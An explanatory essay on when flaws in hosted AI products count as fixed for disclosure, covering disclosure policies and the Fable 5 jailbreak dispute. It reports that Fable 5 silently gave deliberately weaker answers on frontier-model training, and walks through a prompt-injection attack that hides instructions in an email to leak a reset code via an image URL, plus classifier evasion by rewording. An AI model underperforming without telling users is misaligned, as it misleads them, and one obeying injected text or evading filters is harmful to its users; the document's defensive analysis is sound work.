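# When a flaw in a hosted AI product counts as fixed for disclosure purposes

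## What does it mean to fix a flaw in a hosted AI product?

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher reports a security flaw to the product's vendor and gives the vendor time to repair it before making it public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) puts the history of this practice at about thirty years. For much of that time, it dealt with software that people installed on their own machines. Most consumer AI products are instead hosted, which means that they run on the vendor's servers and only the vendor can change them or see which version is running. When the vendor says it has fixed a reported flaw, the researcher has few ways to check, and the two may not mean the same thing by "fixed".

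### From report to publication

The finder of a flaw sends the vendor a report, usually with a proof of concept (a working example of the attack). The vendor acknowledges the report, checks that it describes a real flaw, ranks it against other work and looks for the cause. Then the vendor writes a fix, tests it, distributes it and publishes an account of the flaw. CERT/CC's *Vendor Vulnerability Response Process* gives roughly this order. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has received reports and helped arrange fixes since 1988. Its guidance for vendors also covers providers of AI services.

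While the vendor works on a fix, the finder keeps the flaw private, usually for a limited time. This waiting period, called the disclosure clock, starts when the finder reports the flaw. It ends at the disclosure deadline, after which the finder will publish whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. Published policies differ on how long the wait lasts and what ends it early.

Most obviously, a fix can determine whether a researcher may publish. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) want contracts to let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a reasonable period has passed. They also propose an independent clearing house that would arrange public credit and a bounty, the payment a vendor makes for a useful report, at that point. Both have reported flaws to AI companies and are arguing for one side,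 but the contract terms they quote are clear. Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related findings forbids participants to disclose findings, "even resolved ones", without consent, and OpenAI's puts all prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. A fix does not by itself free researchers in those programmes to publish. Under Anthropic's newer, unpaid programme for cyber-attack findings, however, anyone can report without signing a non-disclosure agreement and can publish after agreeing the timing with the company.

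Customers take "fixed" to mean that they are no longer exposed. A firm that had cut off an assistant's access to its email may restore that access when it hears of a fix. It can also use the date of the fix to decide which weeks of logs to search for a leak.

### What a hosted service takes away

A fix to installed software comes with a new version number and a patch that anyone can analyze. The finder can also run the old build on a spare machine and check that the attack works there but fails on the new version. A hosted service offers none of this. Cattell and colleagues point out that users cannot see the versions, and that nobody outside the vendor can reproduce a problem after the vendor has dealt with it. The finder may then be unable to show that the flaw ever existed. Vendors also retrain many AI systems continually, so an attack can stop working for reasons unrelated to the report.

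A formal model makes the loss easier to pin down. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, set out to derive every possible history of a disclosure case. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* describes the result, which tracks six events, each of which has either happened or not:

- V: the vendor knows of the flaw
- F: a fix is ready
- D: the fix is deployed, meaning that it is running on the systems that need it
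- P: the public knows of the flaw
- X: a method of exploiting it is public
- A: someone has observed attacks that use it

A lower-case letter marks an event that has not yet happened. The vendor's side of a case always moves from vfd to Vfd to VFd to VFD, because a vendor cannot fix a flaw it does not know about or deploy a fix it has not made. Six events could occur in 720 orders, but the model's rules allow only 70. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* lists all 70.

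With installed software, the gap between F and D is wide and public. P normally falls between them, because customers have to hear about a fix before they can install it. After researchers disclosed the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws in 2018, two committees of the US Congress asked whether companies had described patches as "in place" when they were only available. CERT/CC's *Deployment* reprints the exchange, in which CERT/CC agreed that the two are different and that guidance could distinguish them more clearly.

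The vendor of a hosted service also deploys it, so it can develop a fix and deploy it without releasing a patch to customers. People outside the company can't see either step or tell the two apart. GitLab's *Vulnerability Management Definition*, which the company applies to itself, makes the same distinction between packaged and hosted software. GitLab treats a flaw in its packaged software as fixed once customers can get a corrected version, and a flaw in an environment it hosts as fixed only after it has deployed the correction there.

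The model's scoring favors deploying a fix before the public knows about the flaw. This happens in 11 of the 70 histories, including the one with the highest score (V, F, D, P, X, A), which a hosted vendor can reach more easily than anyone else. But the score assumes that deployment (D) has happened, and an outsider cannot observe that. A complete history also contains all six events by definition, so a silent fix (one that the vendor makes without telling the researcher, the customers or the public) leaves the case at D until someone finds out.

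The model also treats deployment as yes-or-no for each deployer, which CERT/CC concedes is a simplification. This is a large simplification for AI products because, as Cattell and colleagues note, machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. A change can make an attack succeed less often without stopping it entirely. The researcher's only check is a retest, which repeats the reported attack after the claimed fix. One failed attempt proves little because the product's answers vary from run to run.

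### Where a fix can go

An AI product has several parts besides its model, the trained network that produces the text. The vendor supplies a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. Filters check the model's input and output, and are often safety classifiers, separate models that block content they classify as harmful. Tools let the model take actions such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. The display is ordinary program code that turns the model's output into what the user sees, including links and pictures.

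A vendor can respond to a flaw by changing the model or the system around it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes both kinds of change to Atlas, a web browser with an agent that clicks and types for the user. In one test, the company's automated attacker planted an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used attacks of this kind to train a new version of the model, which it rolled out to all Atlas users, and it also strengthened the safeguards around the model. It says such findings also lead to changes in monitoring and in the safety instructions in the model's context. The announcement doesn't report how often the attacks worked before and after the changes, so readers can't tell from it how much they helped.

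The planted email is an example of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. The user is usually the victim, and the harm comes from what the product does with their data and accounts. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the adversary, who prompts the model to give output its safeguards are meant to prevent, and the harm is in that output.

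The dispute over how far vendors can fix jailbreaks is partly about what would count as a fix. Google has said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

### Four meanings of "fixed"

Suppose a company's email assistant can read a user's mailbox and answer questions about it. An attacker sends the user a message with a paragraph in white text on a white background. In that paragraph, the attacker tells the assistant to find the latest password-reset code in the mailbox and end its answer with an image whose URL points to the attacker's server and contains the code.

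The next morning the user asks for a summary of new mail. The assistant reads the attacker's message along with the others and follows the instructions in the white paragraph. The app loads pictures automatically, so it requests the picture's address, and the code ends up in the attacker's server log. The user sees a summary and perhaps an empty picture frame. The picture's address served as an exfiltration path, a route for data to leave the product.

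A researcher reports this, and some weeks later the vendor replies that it has fixed the issue.

The vendor may mean that the payload fails. The payload is the exact text, file or link used in one reported attack, here the message with its white paragraph. Filtering for the paragraph's wording or blocking the attacker's domain would stop it, but the leak may well return if the attacker translates the paragraph into Portuguese or registers another domain. A change that stops the reported payload but leaves a close variant working is usually called an incomplete fix. CERT/CC warns vendors of ordinary software against this: "Do not just fix the proof-of-concept".

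A vendor that said the technique fails would be making a much larger claim. The technique is the general method of steering the assistant with a hidden paragraph in an incoming message, so the vendor would be claiming that this never works, however the attacker words the paragraph. Nobody can try every wording, and a large number of blocked attacks can make the testing look more complete than it is.

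Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool collected 7,132 working injections and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods new to both. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection gave way in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to repetition, because once a tool has a working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it keeps rewording it. The test was small, and the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, but the pattern held in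 three of the four set-ups. This suggests that a vendor could block thousands of payloads and still address only a few techniques.

The vendor may instead have blocked the harmful consequence, for example by stopping the app from loading pictures from outside addresses. The white paragraph still makes the assistant write out the address with the code in it, but nothing requests that address, so the code isn't sent anywhere. A researcher can check this fairly well by watching which addresses the app contacts, because ordinary software does the blocking and does it the same way each time. But strangers can still manipulate the assistant. They might make it give a false summary or, if it can also send mail, forward documents. OpenAI illustrates the danger with nearly the same case, in which tax documents go to an attacker's address.

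Finally, "fixed" can mean that the vendor has removed the root cause, the property of the system that makes the technique possible. What counts as the root cause depends largely on how the researcher described the flaw. If the researcher reports that the assistant leaks mail through image URLs, the vendor can answer that the cause was automatic image loading, which ordinary engineering can remove completely. If the researcher reports that the assistant follows instructions in strangers' mail, the cause lies in the model. Both descriptions fit the same attack, so a vendor and a researcher can disagree about whether it is fixed while both are telling the truth.

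### Why prompt injection has no known complete remedy

SQL injection, the older attack that prompt injection most resembles, does have a remedy. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written site passes them to its database, which executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database cannot interpret a visitor's input as an instruction.

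In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why nothing similar is available for language models. A language model receives the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. It has no separate category of "data" for a safeguard to enforce. Developers can train a model to prioritise certain instructions, mark outside material as data or try to detect attacks, but each of these methods adds a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. He therefore thinks it "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection as they did SQL injection.

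OpenAI reached much the same view that month, calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a researcher from OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, still called it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. These statements do not prove that the problem is unsolvable, because David C's argument concerns current language models, and a different design might keep instructions and data apart. A vendor also has some interest in keeping expectations low, but the British agency has no product to defend, and its explanation does not depend on any one company's engineering.

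The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had earlier found that patches for machine learning systems often only partly fix a flaw, and advised that disclosures should emphasise mitigations over patches.

For the email assistant, that leaves measures that limit what a successful injection can do. David C relays a rule that while a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's message would then have no access to the rest of the mailbox, so the white paragraph could not be used to steal the code. The assistant would also be less useful, since much of its value comes from reading strangers' mail together with the user's own. He suggests that a language model may not be suitable for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

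## What do existing disclosure rules say ends the waiting period?

The waiting period can end on a set date, when the vendor fixes the flaw, or when the vendor agrees to publication. Some policies combine these. Only a set date lets a researcher publish without first deciding which of the four meanings of "fixed" applies. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero, a team that finds flaws in widely used software, switched to a set date partly for that reason.

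### Project Zero's move to a fixed date

Project Zero's 2021 *90+30 policy* gave a vendor 90 days from the report to make a patch available to users. If the vendor met that deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing, so that users could install the patch. Otherwise, the team published on day 90. A vendor that needed slightly longer could ask for 14 more days.

This gave vendors an interest in what counted as "fixed". A fix on day 47 led to publication on day 77, sooner than if the vendor had done nothing, while a fix on day 83 delayed publication to day 113. A fix on day 60 made no difference to the publication date. After that, a vendor gained time if the team accepted its fix, up to a limit of day 120.

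Project Zero (2019) ended the waiting period when a fix was "made available to users", a phrase it attached to every report. Willis (2025), writing for the team, argued that for the end user a flaw is fixed only once they have installed the update. Neither test suits a hosted product well, because its users have nothing to download and the 30 days for installation therefore don't protect them.

*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced the replacement. From 13 November 2026, the team publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The wait falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The two main reasons she gives for the shorter waits are that language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner and help them work out an attack from a patch almost as soon as the patch appears.

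Her reason for dropping the fix as a trigger is more practical. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it often had to write to a vendor several times before both agreed that a flaw was fixed. She calls the question of when a flaw is fixed "always [...] challenging and somewhat unresolved", particularly for code that vendors do not ship to users. She expects it to get harder as vendors try remedies other than patches, such as temporarily disabling part of a program. Blocking outside images in the email assistant would be one such remedy.

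Project Zero will still track whether vendors have fixed its findings and tell them when they have not, but this no longer affects the disclosure date. Silvanovich adds that the team can now describe how users are protected without making a yes-or-no judgement that has consequences for the vendor. This is an advantage for hosted AI products, where a change may block the harm but leave the assistant open to manipulation.

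The drawback is that the team will publish some flaws while attackers can still exploit them. Its record under the earlier rules suggests this need not happen often. Of 1,927 flaws it counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension. The team published the other 60 without a patch. Before it had deadlines, its researchers let vendors choose the timing for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months. These are the team's own figures, and they cannot show how many vendors will fix flaws within 30 days.

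ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who fears that software maintainers will "burn out and give up". Vendors that Project Zero consulted similarly worried that companies unable to meet a deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich cites this worry as a reason for shortening the wait in stages.

One argument for a fixed disclosure date is weaker for prompt injection. Project Zero has long argued that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers little, because turning one of its reports into a working attack takes considerable skill and time. But a prompt injection payload may be a paragraph of ordinary English that anyone can copy, and Project Zero also says that attackers prefer published flaws that need little further work. Still, a hosted vendor can at least deploy an emergency block without waiting for customers to install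 it.

### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic has one policy for flaws that others report in its own products and another for flaws it finds in other people's software using its Claude models. The waiting period ends differently under each.

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (March 2026), the company aims to share details of a flaw after 90 days or "after a patch is released, whichever comes first". It generally holds back the full technical details until 45 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. It may allow a maintainer who is making progress another 14 days. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 30 days, Anthropic aims to take the matter to an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the waiting period ends.

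Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the waiting period to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the change applies to flaws reported from 1 January 2027, and the delay between a patch and the release of full technical details falls to 30 days.

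Anthropic's bug bounty rules of May 2026 ask outside researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw "until you have received written confirmation from us". They set no date after which researchers may publish without that confirmation. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But it doesn't specify what it will confirm. It could confirm that it has deployed a fix, that it has decided against one, or that it no longer objects to publication.

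Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, has nearly the same condition, but with "prior written notice" instead of written confirmation. In it, Anthropic also promises to collaborate on timely disclosure and, where applicable, to confirm its remediation strategy within an established timeline. The bounty rules contain neither promise. Those rules matter more now because Anthropic closed its separate, unpaid disclosure programme in May 2026 and directed new reports to the bounty programme.

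A researcher who publishes without the confirmation takes a legal risk. Anthropic promises not to sue people who it alone judges have made a good-faith effort to follow the policy, and it generally presumes good faith only in those who abide by it. Researchers who publish early don't automatically lose this protection, but the company whose flaw they published decides whether they keep it.

The two policies also differ on what the responsible party has to do. For flaws in its own systems, Anthropic promises steps to "address, mitigate, or remediate" them "to the extent feasible". A mitigation reduces the harm or the chance of an attack, while remediation removes the flaw, and either would satisfy this wording. When Anthropic reports an ordinary flaw to someone else, only a patch ends the wait early. For critical flaws that attackers are already exploiting, it aims for a "patch or mitigation"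 within seven days.

Anthropic can also close a report before it fixes the flaw, so the attack may still work. The company is preparing a general fix for attacks that bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming tool, and warns that it will probably close new reports of such attacks as duplicates if that fix will cover them. It may pay $100 for a report that leads it only to describe a risk in its documentation. That description may help users avoid the danger, but it doesn't change how the product behaves.

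Part of the difference between the two policies has a reasonable explanation. Anthropic's outbound policy covers open-source software, and closed-source software that it has permission to test. Both sides can see when a patch to open-source software appears, but somebody inside the company has to announce a change to a hosted service. That explains why Anthropic must tell researchers about a fix, but not why they have no date on which they may publish if it never does. If anything, a researcher who cannot see a fix needs a deadline more than one who can.

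### Is the same asymmetry found at Google?

Google also both reports flaws and receives reports of them, and it asks less of outside researchers. Google's *Expanding Transparency* describes a long-standing bargain in which the company fixes reported flaws "in a sensible timeframe" and researchers give "reasonable advance notice" before they publish. Google asks only for warning, so the researcher chooses the publication date. Neither phrase specifies a number of days, so Google and a researcher could still disagree about what is reasonable, but the researcher does not have to keep a report private indefinitely if Google doesn't respond.

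Google does use a fix to time its own publication of reports. It will automatically publish reports submitted on or after 1 December 2026 that earn a reward of $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the flaw was fixed and at least seven since Google issued the reward and told the researcher. Reports from special events and some grants are exempt. Google runs the programme, so its own record of the fix presumably starts the 30 days. A disagreement about that record would delay Google's publication but would not stop the researcher from publishing.

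Google's rules for reporting flaws to other vendors are more precise than its rules for flaws reported to Google, because Project Zero gives vendors an exact date. Neither set of rules makes publication depend on the vendor's consent. Anthropic's rule for flaws reported to it does, as do the weapons-related bounty terms at Anthropic and OpenAI that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise.

Suppose the email assistant's vendor responds to the report on day 40 by stopping the app from loading outside images, and the researcher objects that the assistant still obeys hidden instructions. The table applies each rule as though it covered this case, to show how much the choice of rule matters.

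| Rule | If the change counts as a fix | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Publication on day 70 | Publication on day 90 |
| Project Zero's current rule, announced by Silvanovich | Publication on day 90 | Publication on day 90 |
| Anthropic, for flaws Claude finds (March 2026) | Some details from day 40, full details around day 85 | Publication on day 90 |
| Anthropic, for flaws reported to it | When Anthropic confirms in writing | When Anthropic confirms in writing |
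| Google, for flaws reported to it | After reasonable notice; Google may publish from day 70 | After reasonable notice |

In two of these rows, the researcher would publish sooner by accepting the vendor's claim. That would change if the vendor had acted on day 80, because accepting the claim under Project Zero's old rule would then have delayed publication to day 110. Under Anthropic's new 30-day limit for serious flaws, details would come out on day 30, before the vendor had changed anything.

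### How Anthropic corrects a patch date

A rule that counts days from a patch needs a reliable date for the patch. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that Claude finds in open-source software. For each flaw, it first publishes a hash, a short string computed from the private record of the finding. Changing the record would change the hash, so readers can later check that the published record matches the original. Anthropic adds the status and severity after sending the report to the maintainer, and reveals the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure window closes.

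If Anthropic publishes a wrong patch date, it leaves the date on the finding's timeline and words the entry as a correction. In the data file behind the ledger, the date moves from the "patched_at" field to "corrected_patched_at". Readers can then see that the company gave a patch date and withdrew it. This is useful because the date can affect when full technical details appear, and deleting it would hide why the handling of a case had changed.

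The ledger is limited evidence of a fix. The record behind the hash includes the description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it, but no patch date, so readers rely on Anthropic to keep corrections visible. The company also defines "patched upstream" to mean that a patch has landed since it sent the report. An incomplete fix could meet that definition, because it does not require that anyone repeat the attack or that users have received the patch.

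Even so, Anthropic offers nothing comparable to researchers who report flaws in its own products. Neither of its policies for incoming reports includes a public record of when the company declared a flaw fixed, or a procedure for withdrawing that claim. A vendor of a hosted product could keep such a record without revealing its model versions, since each entry needs only a hash, the date of the report, the date of the claimed fix and any correction.

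### How many AI vendors have a rule at all?

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, by Piao, Li and Woods (2025), is the widest survey. It covers 264 companies, taken from product lists in nine AI-related categories by Gartner, a market-research firm. Piao, Li and Woods looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches. They sorted the policies' contents into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection, and traced how the passages about AI changed up to August 2025.

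The study found no disclosure channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI-related flaws. Among companies that build models, about half mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel.

Company policies often lack guidelines on disclosure, which would answer a researcher's question about publication. Such guidelines appeared in 56% of the policies that mentioned AI and 50% of those that did not. Of all 264 companies, including those with no policy, about a third had disclosure guidelines.

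Commitments on timing were also uneven. Piao and colleagues found them in 65% of the policies that mentioned AI (about 31 companies) and in 31% of the others. The category covers timelines for a reply as well as for a resolution, so the 65% is not the share of AI vendors that promise a prompt fix. Some vendors specified a period such as 90 days, while others promised only to respond as soon as possible. Companies with fuller policies were also more likely to mention AI, so the gap may be due more to better-developed security programmes than to any special commitment to repairing AI flaws.

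Vendors have put more effort into deciding which AI flaws they will accept. Changes to scope and eligibility made up more than 57% of the 205 policy changes in the study. Microsoft revised its AI provisions more often than any other company, but mostly to refine how it evaluates and pays for reports. Among companies that addressed prompt injection, ten accepted reports of it and four excluded them. For jailbreaks, three companies accepted reports and eight excluded them.

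Some vendors justified the exclusion by describing the behaviour as expected, and others objected that researchers could not reproduce it consistently. OpenAI described some issues in its policy as ones that "cannot be fixed directly", and Google warned in its policy that fully mitigating jailbreaks might be infeasible. If a vendor takes this view, a rule that makes researchers wait for a fix may never let them publish.

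Under Project Zero's older rules, when a vendor said it would not issue a patch, Project Zero marked the report "WontFix" and published the technical details, reasoning that a vendor that sees no security flaw has no need for secrecy. The new policy's short list of exceptions does not include this, so a refusal may no longer lead to earlier publication unless the vendor asks for it, but the fixed deadline still applies. Anthropic's inbound policies have no clause releasing a researcher whose report the company rejects, although its bounty rules also refer researchers to the disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the programme.

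## Is a flaw fixed when a filter blocks the reported attack?

A filter is often the quickest change a hosted vendor can make, because it doesn't require changing the model. The email assistant's vendor might deploy one the day the report arrives. Whether the filter should count as a fix depends mostly on what it blocks besides the reported message.

### How filters work and what they cost

The simplest filter compares each incoming text with a list of known attacks. The list usually holds hashes of the attacks rather than their text, and the product drops any message whose hash appears on it. This stops the reported payload every time and blocks almost no harmless messages, since nobody else is likely to send exactly the same paragraph. But even an extra space changes the hash, so an attacker can get past the filter without knowing how it works.

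A pattern rule matches a form of words instead of an exact text. Programmers usually write one as a regular expression, a formula that might specify the word "send", then up to fifty other characters, then a web address. Such a rule covers every rewording that keeps the pattern, but an attacker can evade it with a synonym or another language. It also blocks a colleague's harmless message that says "please send the form to" and gives the tax office's web address. The vendor can narrow the rule to let that message through, but the rule will then miss more attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write rules of this kind and revise them until they caught sample attacks while blocking as few harmless prompts as possible.

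A safety classifier estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, and the product blocks anything that scores above a threshold. The classifier has learned from examples, so it can catch an attack that shares no wording with earlier ones. To get past it, an attacker has to reword the attack so that it scores below the threshold and still works on the main model, which is usually harder than finding a synonym for a blocked word. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests.

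Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the company's cybersecurity classifiers, which block some requests that are probably harmless. An attack that gets slightly past the classifiers should then reach only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, than for any earlier launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged the filters "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model".

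The same article describes a filter that users could not see. At launch, people who asked Fable 5 for help with training frontier language models got deliberately weaker answers without being told. After complaints, Anthropic replaced this with a visible handover to an older model. A researcher who retests an attack against a silent filter and gets a poor answer can't tell whether the filter acted or the attack just failed that time.

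Vendors also loosen classifiers. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to include more detailed exemptions for harmless uses, then retrained the classifier on data made from the new rules. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company verified that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful content. A classifier that generally triggers could still miss a particular attack that the earlier version blocked. If a vendor has closed a report because a classifier blocks the attack, someone needs to repeat the attack after each revision.

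Finally, a vendor can train a classifier on the reported attack. Training on one example does little, so the vendor first has a language model write many imitations of the attack, then trains the classifier on these and on harmless texts. The retrained classifier should block rewordings that resemble the imitations, but an attacker may get through with a version unlike any of them. If few of the harmless texts resemble the attack, the classifier may learn to block everything that does, including harmless text. A vendor can also train the main model on reported attacks, as OpenAI did with Atlas.

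### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for more than two weeks. The company had released it on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, received Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had classifiers meant to keep the model's strongest hacking abilities from the public.

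Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past those classifiers. Anthropic says their prompts got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon shared its findings with administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

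Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. A letter imposing export controls arrived that evening. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

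The government argued that Anthropic could have avoided the export controls. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. According to the same report, the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, attackers could have used those abilities while Fable 5 stayed online, and it was reasonable to ask Anthropic to withdraw the model until it had a fix.

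A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The two accounts conflict, and both come from people with a stake in the dispute.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, Anthropic did not deny that the method worked but argued that it was too minor to justify a recall. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few simple, known vulnerabilities, and it said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It added that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also warned that if regulators applied the same standard to every company, they would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

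Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Writing for Luta Security, she said that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model less useful for defence. She told Axios that the researchers had got their results with questions that defenders would normally ask. A filter has no suspicious wording to detect in such questions, so it has to block the work itself, and the people who do that work are mostly trying to make software safer.

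More than 100 security experts and technology executives, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* describes the letter and adds that nobody yet knows how to build a language model that can't be broken. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, criticizes the process more than either side. It calls the severity of the jailbreak "contested" and calls for two government bodies to set up a standing procedure for such cases. They would reproduce a reported attack and its variants, then test the attack on other companies' models.

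Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that targets the behaviour described in the Amazon report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. S&P Global calls the outcome a partial reversal of the restriction.

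### What "over 99%" leaves open

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases, but does not say how many cases it tested or what it counted as a case. The variety of the attempts matters more than their number. Running one Amazon prompt a thousand times would show little more than whether the classifier blocks that prompt. Many different prompts that use the same method would give better evidence about the technique. Even a failure rate below 1% matters if an attacker can keep trying.

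Anthropic does not report testing the new classifier against prompts rewritten to get past it. It built the classifier to stop the reported behaviour, so the classifier should score well on that behaviour. That score does not measure how well it works against people who know it is there. Anthropic expects people to try to get past it, and says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

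Anthropic says that when an attempt still gets through, the model may give information that "isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker". This is a judgement about harm, and the company doesn't say who made it or how. Anthropic also judged the original outputs to be routine defensive work, and the government disagreed. The company hasn't given people who doubted that earlier judgement a separate reason to accept this one.

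The handover of blocked requests to Opus 4.8 further complicates the claim. Anthropic tested other models and found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities as in the Amazon report and write the same exploit demonstration. A user whose request Fable 5 blocks may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8. This is consistent with Anthropic's stated aim of withholding only the abilities unique to its strongest models, but it means that, on Anthropic's account, the classifier blocks something that gave attackers no new advantage. The government holds that the bypass exposed much more, in which case the handover to a weaker model takes a real ability away from attackers. The two sides could agree that the filter works and still disagree about whether it fixed a serious flaw.

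Anthropic reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested its earlier and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That wording is Anthropic's, not CAISI's, and it also covers the earlier safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had got past, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier helped. The government's decision to lift the controls is better evidence that it was satisfied, but the classifier may not have been the only reason, because Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and to share information about jailbreaks faster.

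Amazon has accepted the change too. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, chief information security officer of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, writes that her AI red team (staff who attack systems to test them) worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections. She believes the latest version further reduces the risk of misuse. In an ordinary disclosure case, this would mean the finder agreed that the vendor had fixed the flaw, and Amazon presumably knows its own report better than anyone outside the company. But Amazon gave no test results, and it sells access to Fable 5.

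Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. A filter that blocked every coding request would stop the Amazon technique in 100% of cases, so without that figure outsiders cannot tell how far the classifier recognises the technique and how far it just flags more coding work. Moussouris had predicted this kind of disruption to harmless work. Handing flagged requests to Opus 4.8 reduces the disruption, because the user still gets an answer, though from a weaker model.

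### Bargury's objection and the reply to it

The security researcher Michael Bargury had argued a year earlier that vendors should not call such changes fixes. His April 2025 essay, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, is about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. He thinks blocking one prompt does little for users because another will surface, "often the same day". He also thinks calling the flaw fixed is harmful, because defenders relax while the danger remains.

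An attacker who takes control of an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user. Bargury therefore thinks the risk comes from the powers the vendor chose to give the agent. Customers need to know about those powers when they decide whether to use the agent, and they can't learn about them from an announcement that the vendor has blocked a particular message. He still thinks private disclosure can be appropriate when a vendor has made a risky design choice without realising it. In that case, the report should be about the agent's architecture rather than a specific prompt.

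He suggests treating prompt injections like malware. Defenders publicly share the hash of a newly found malicious program as soon as they can, but they don't claim that blocking one hash fixes malware.

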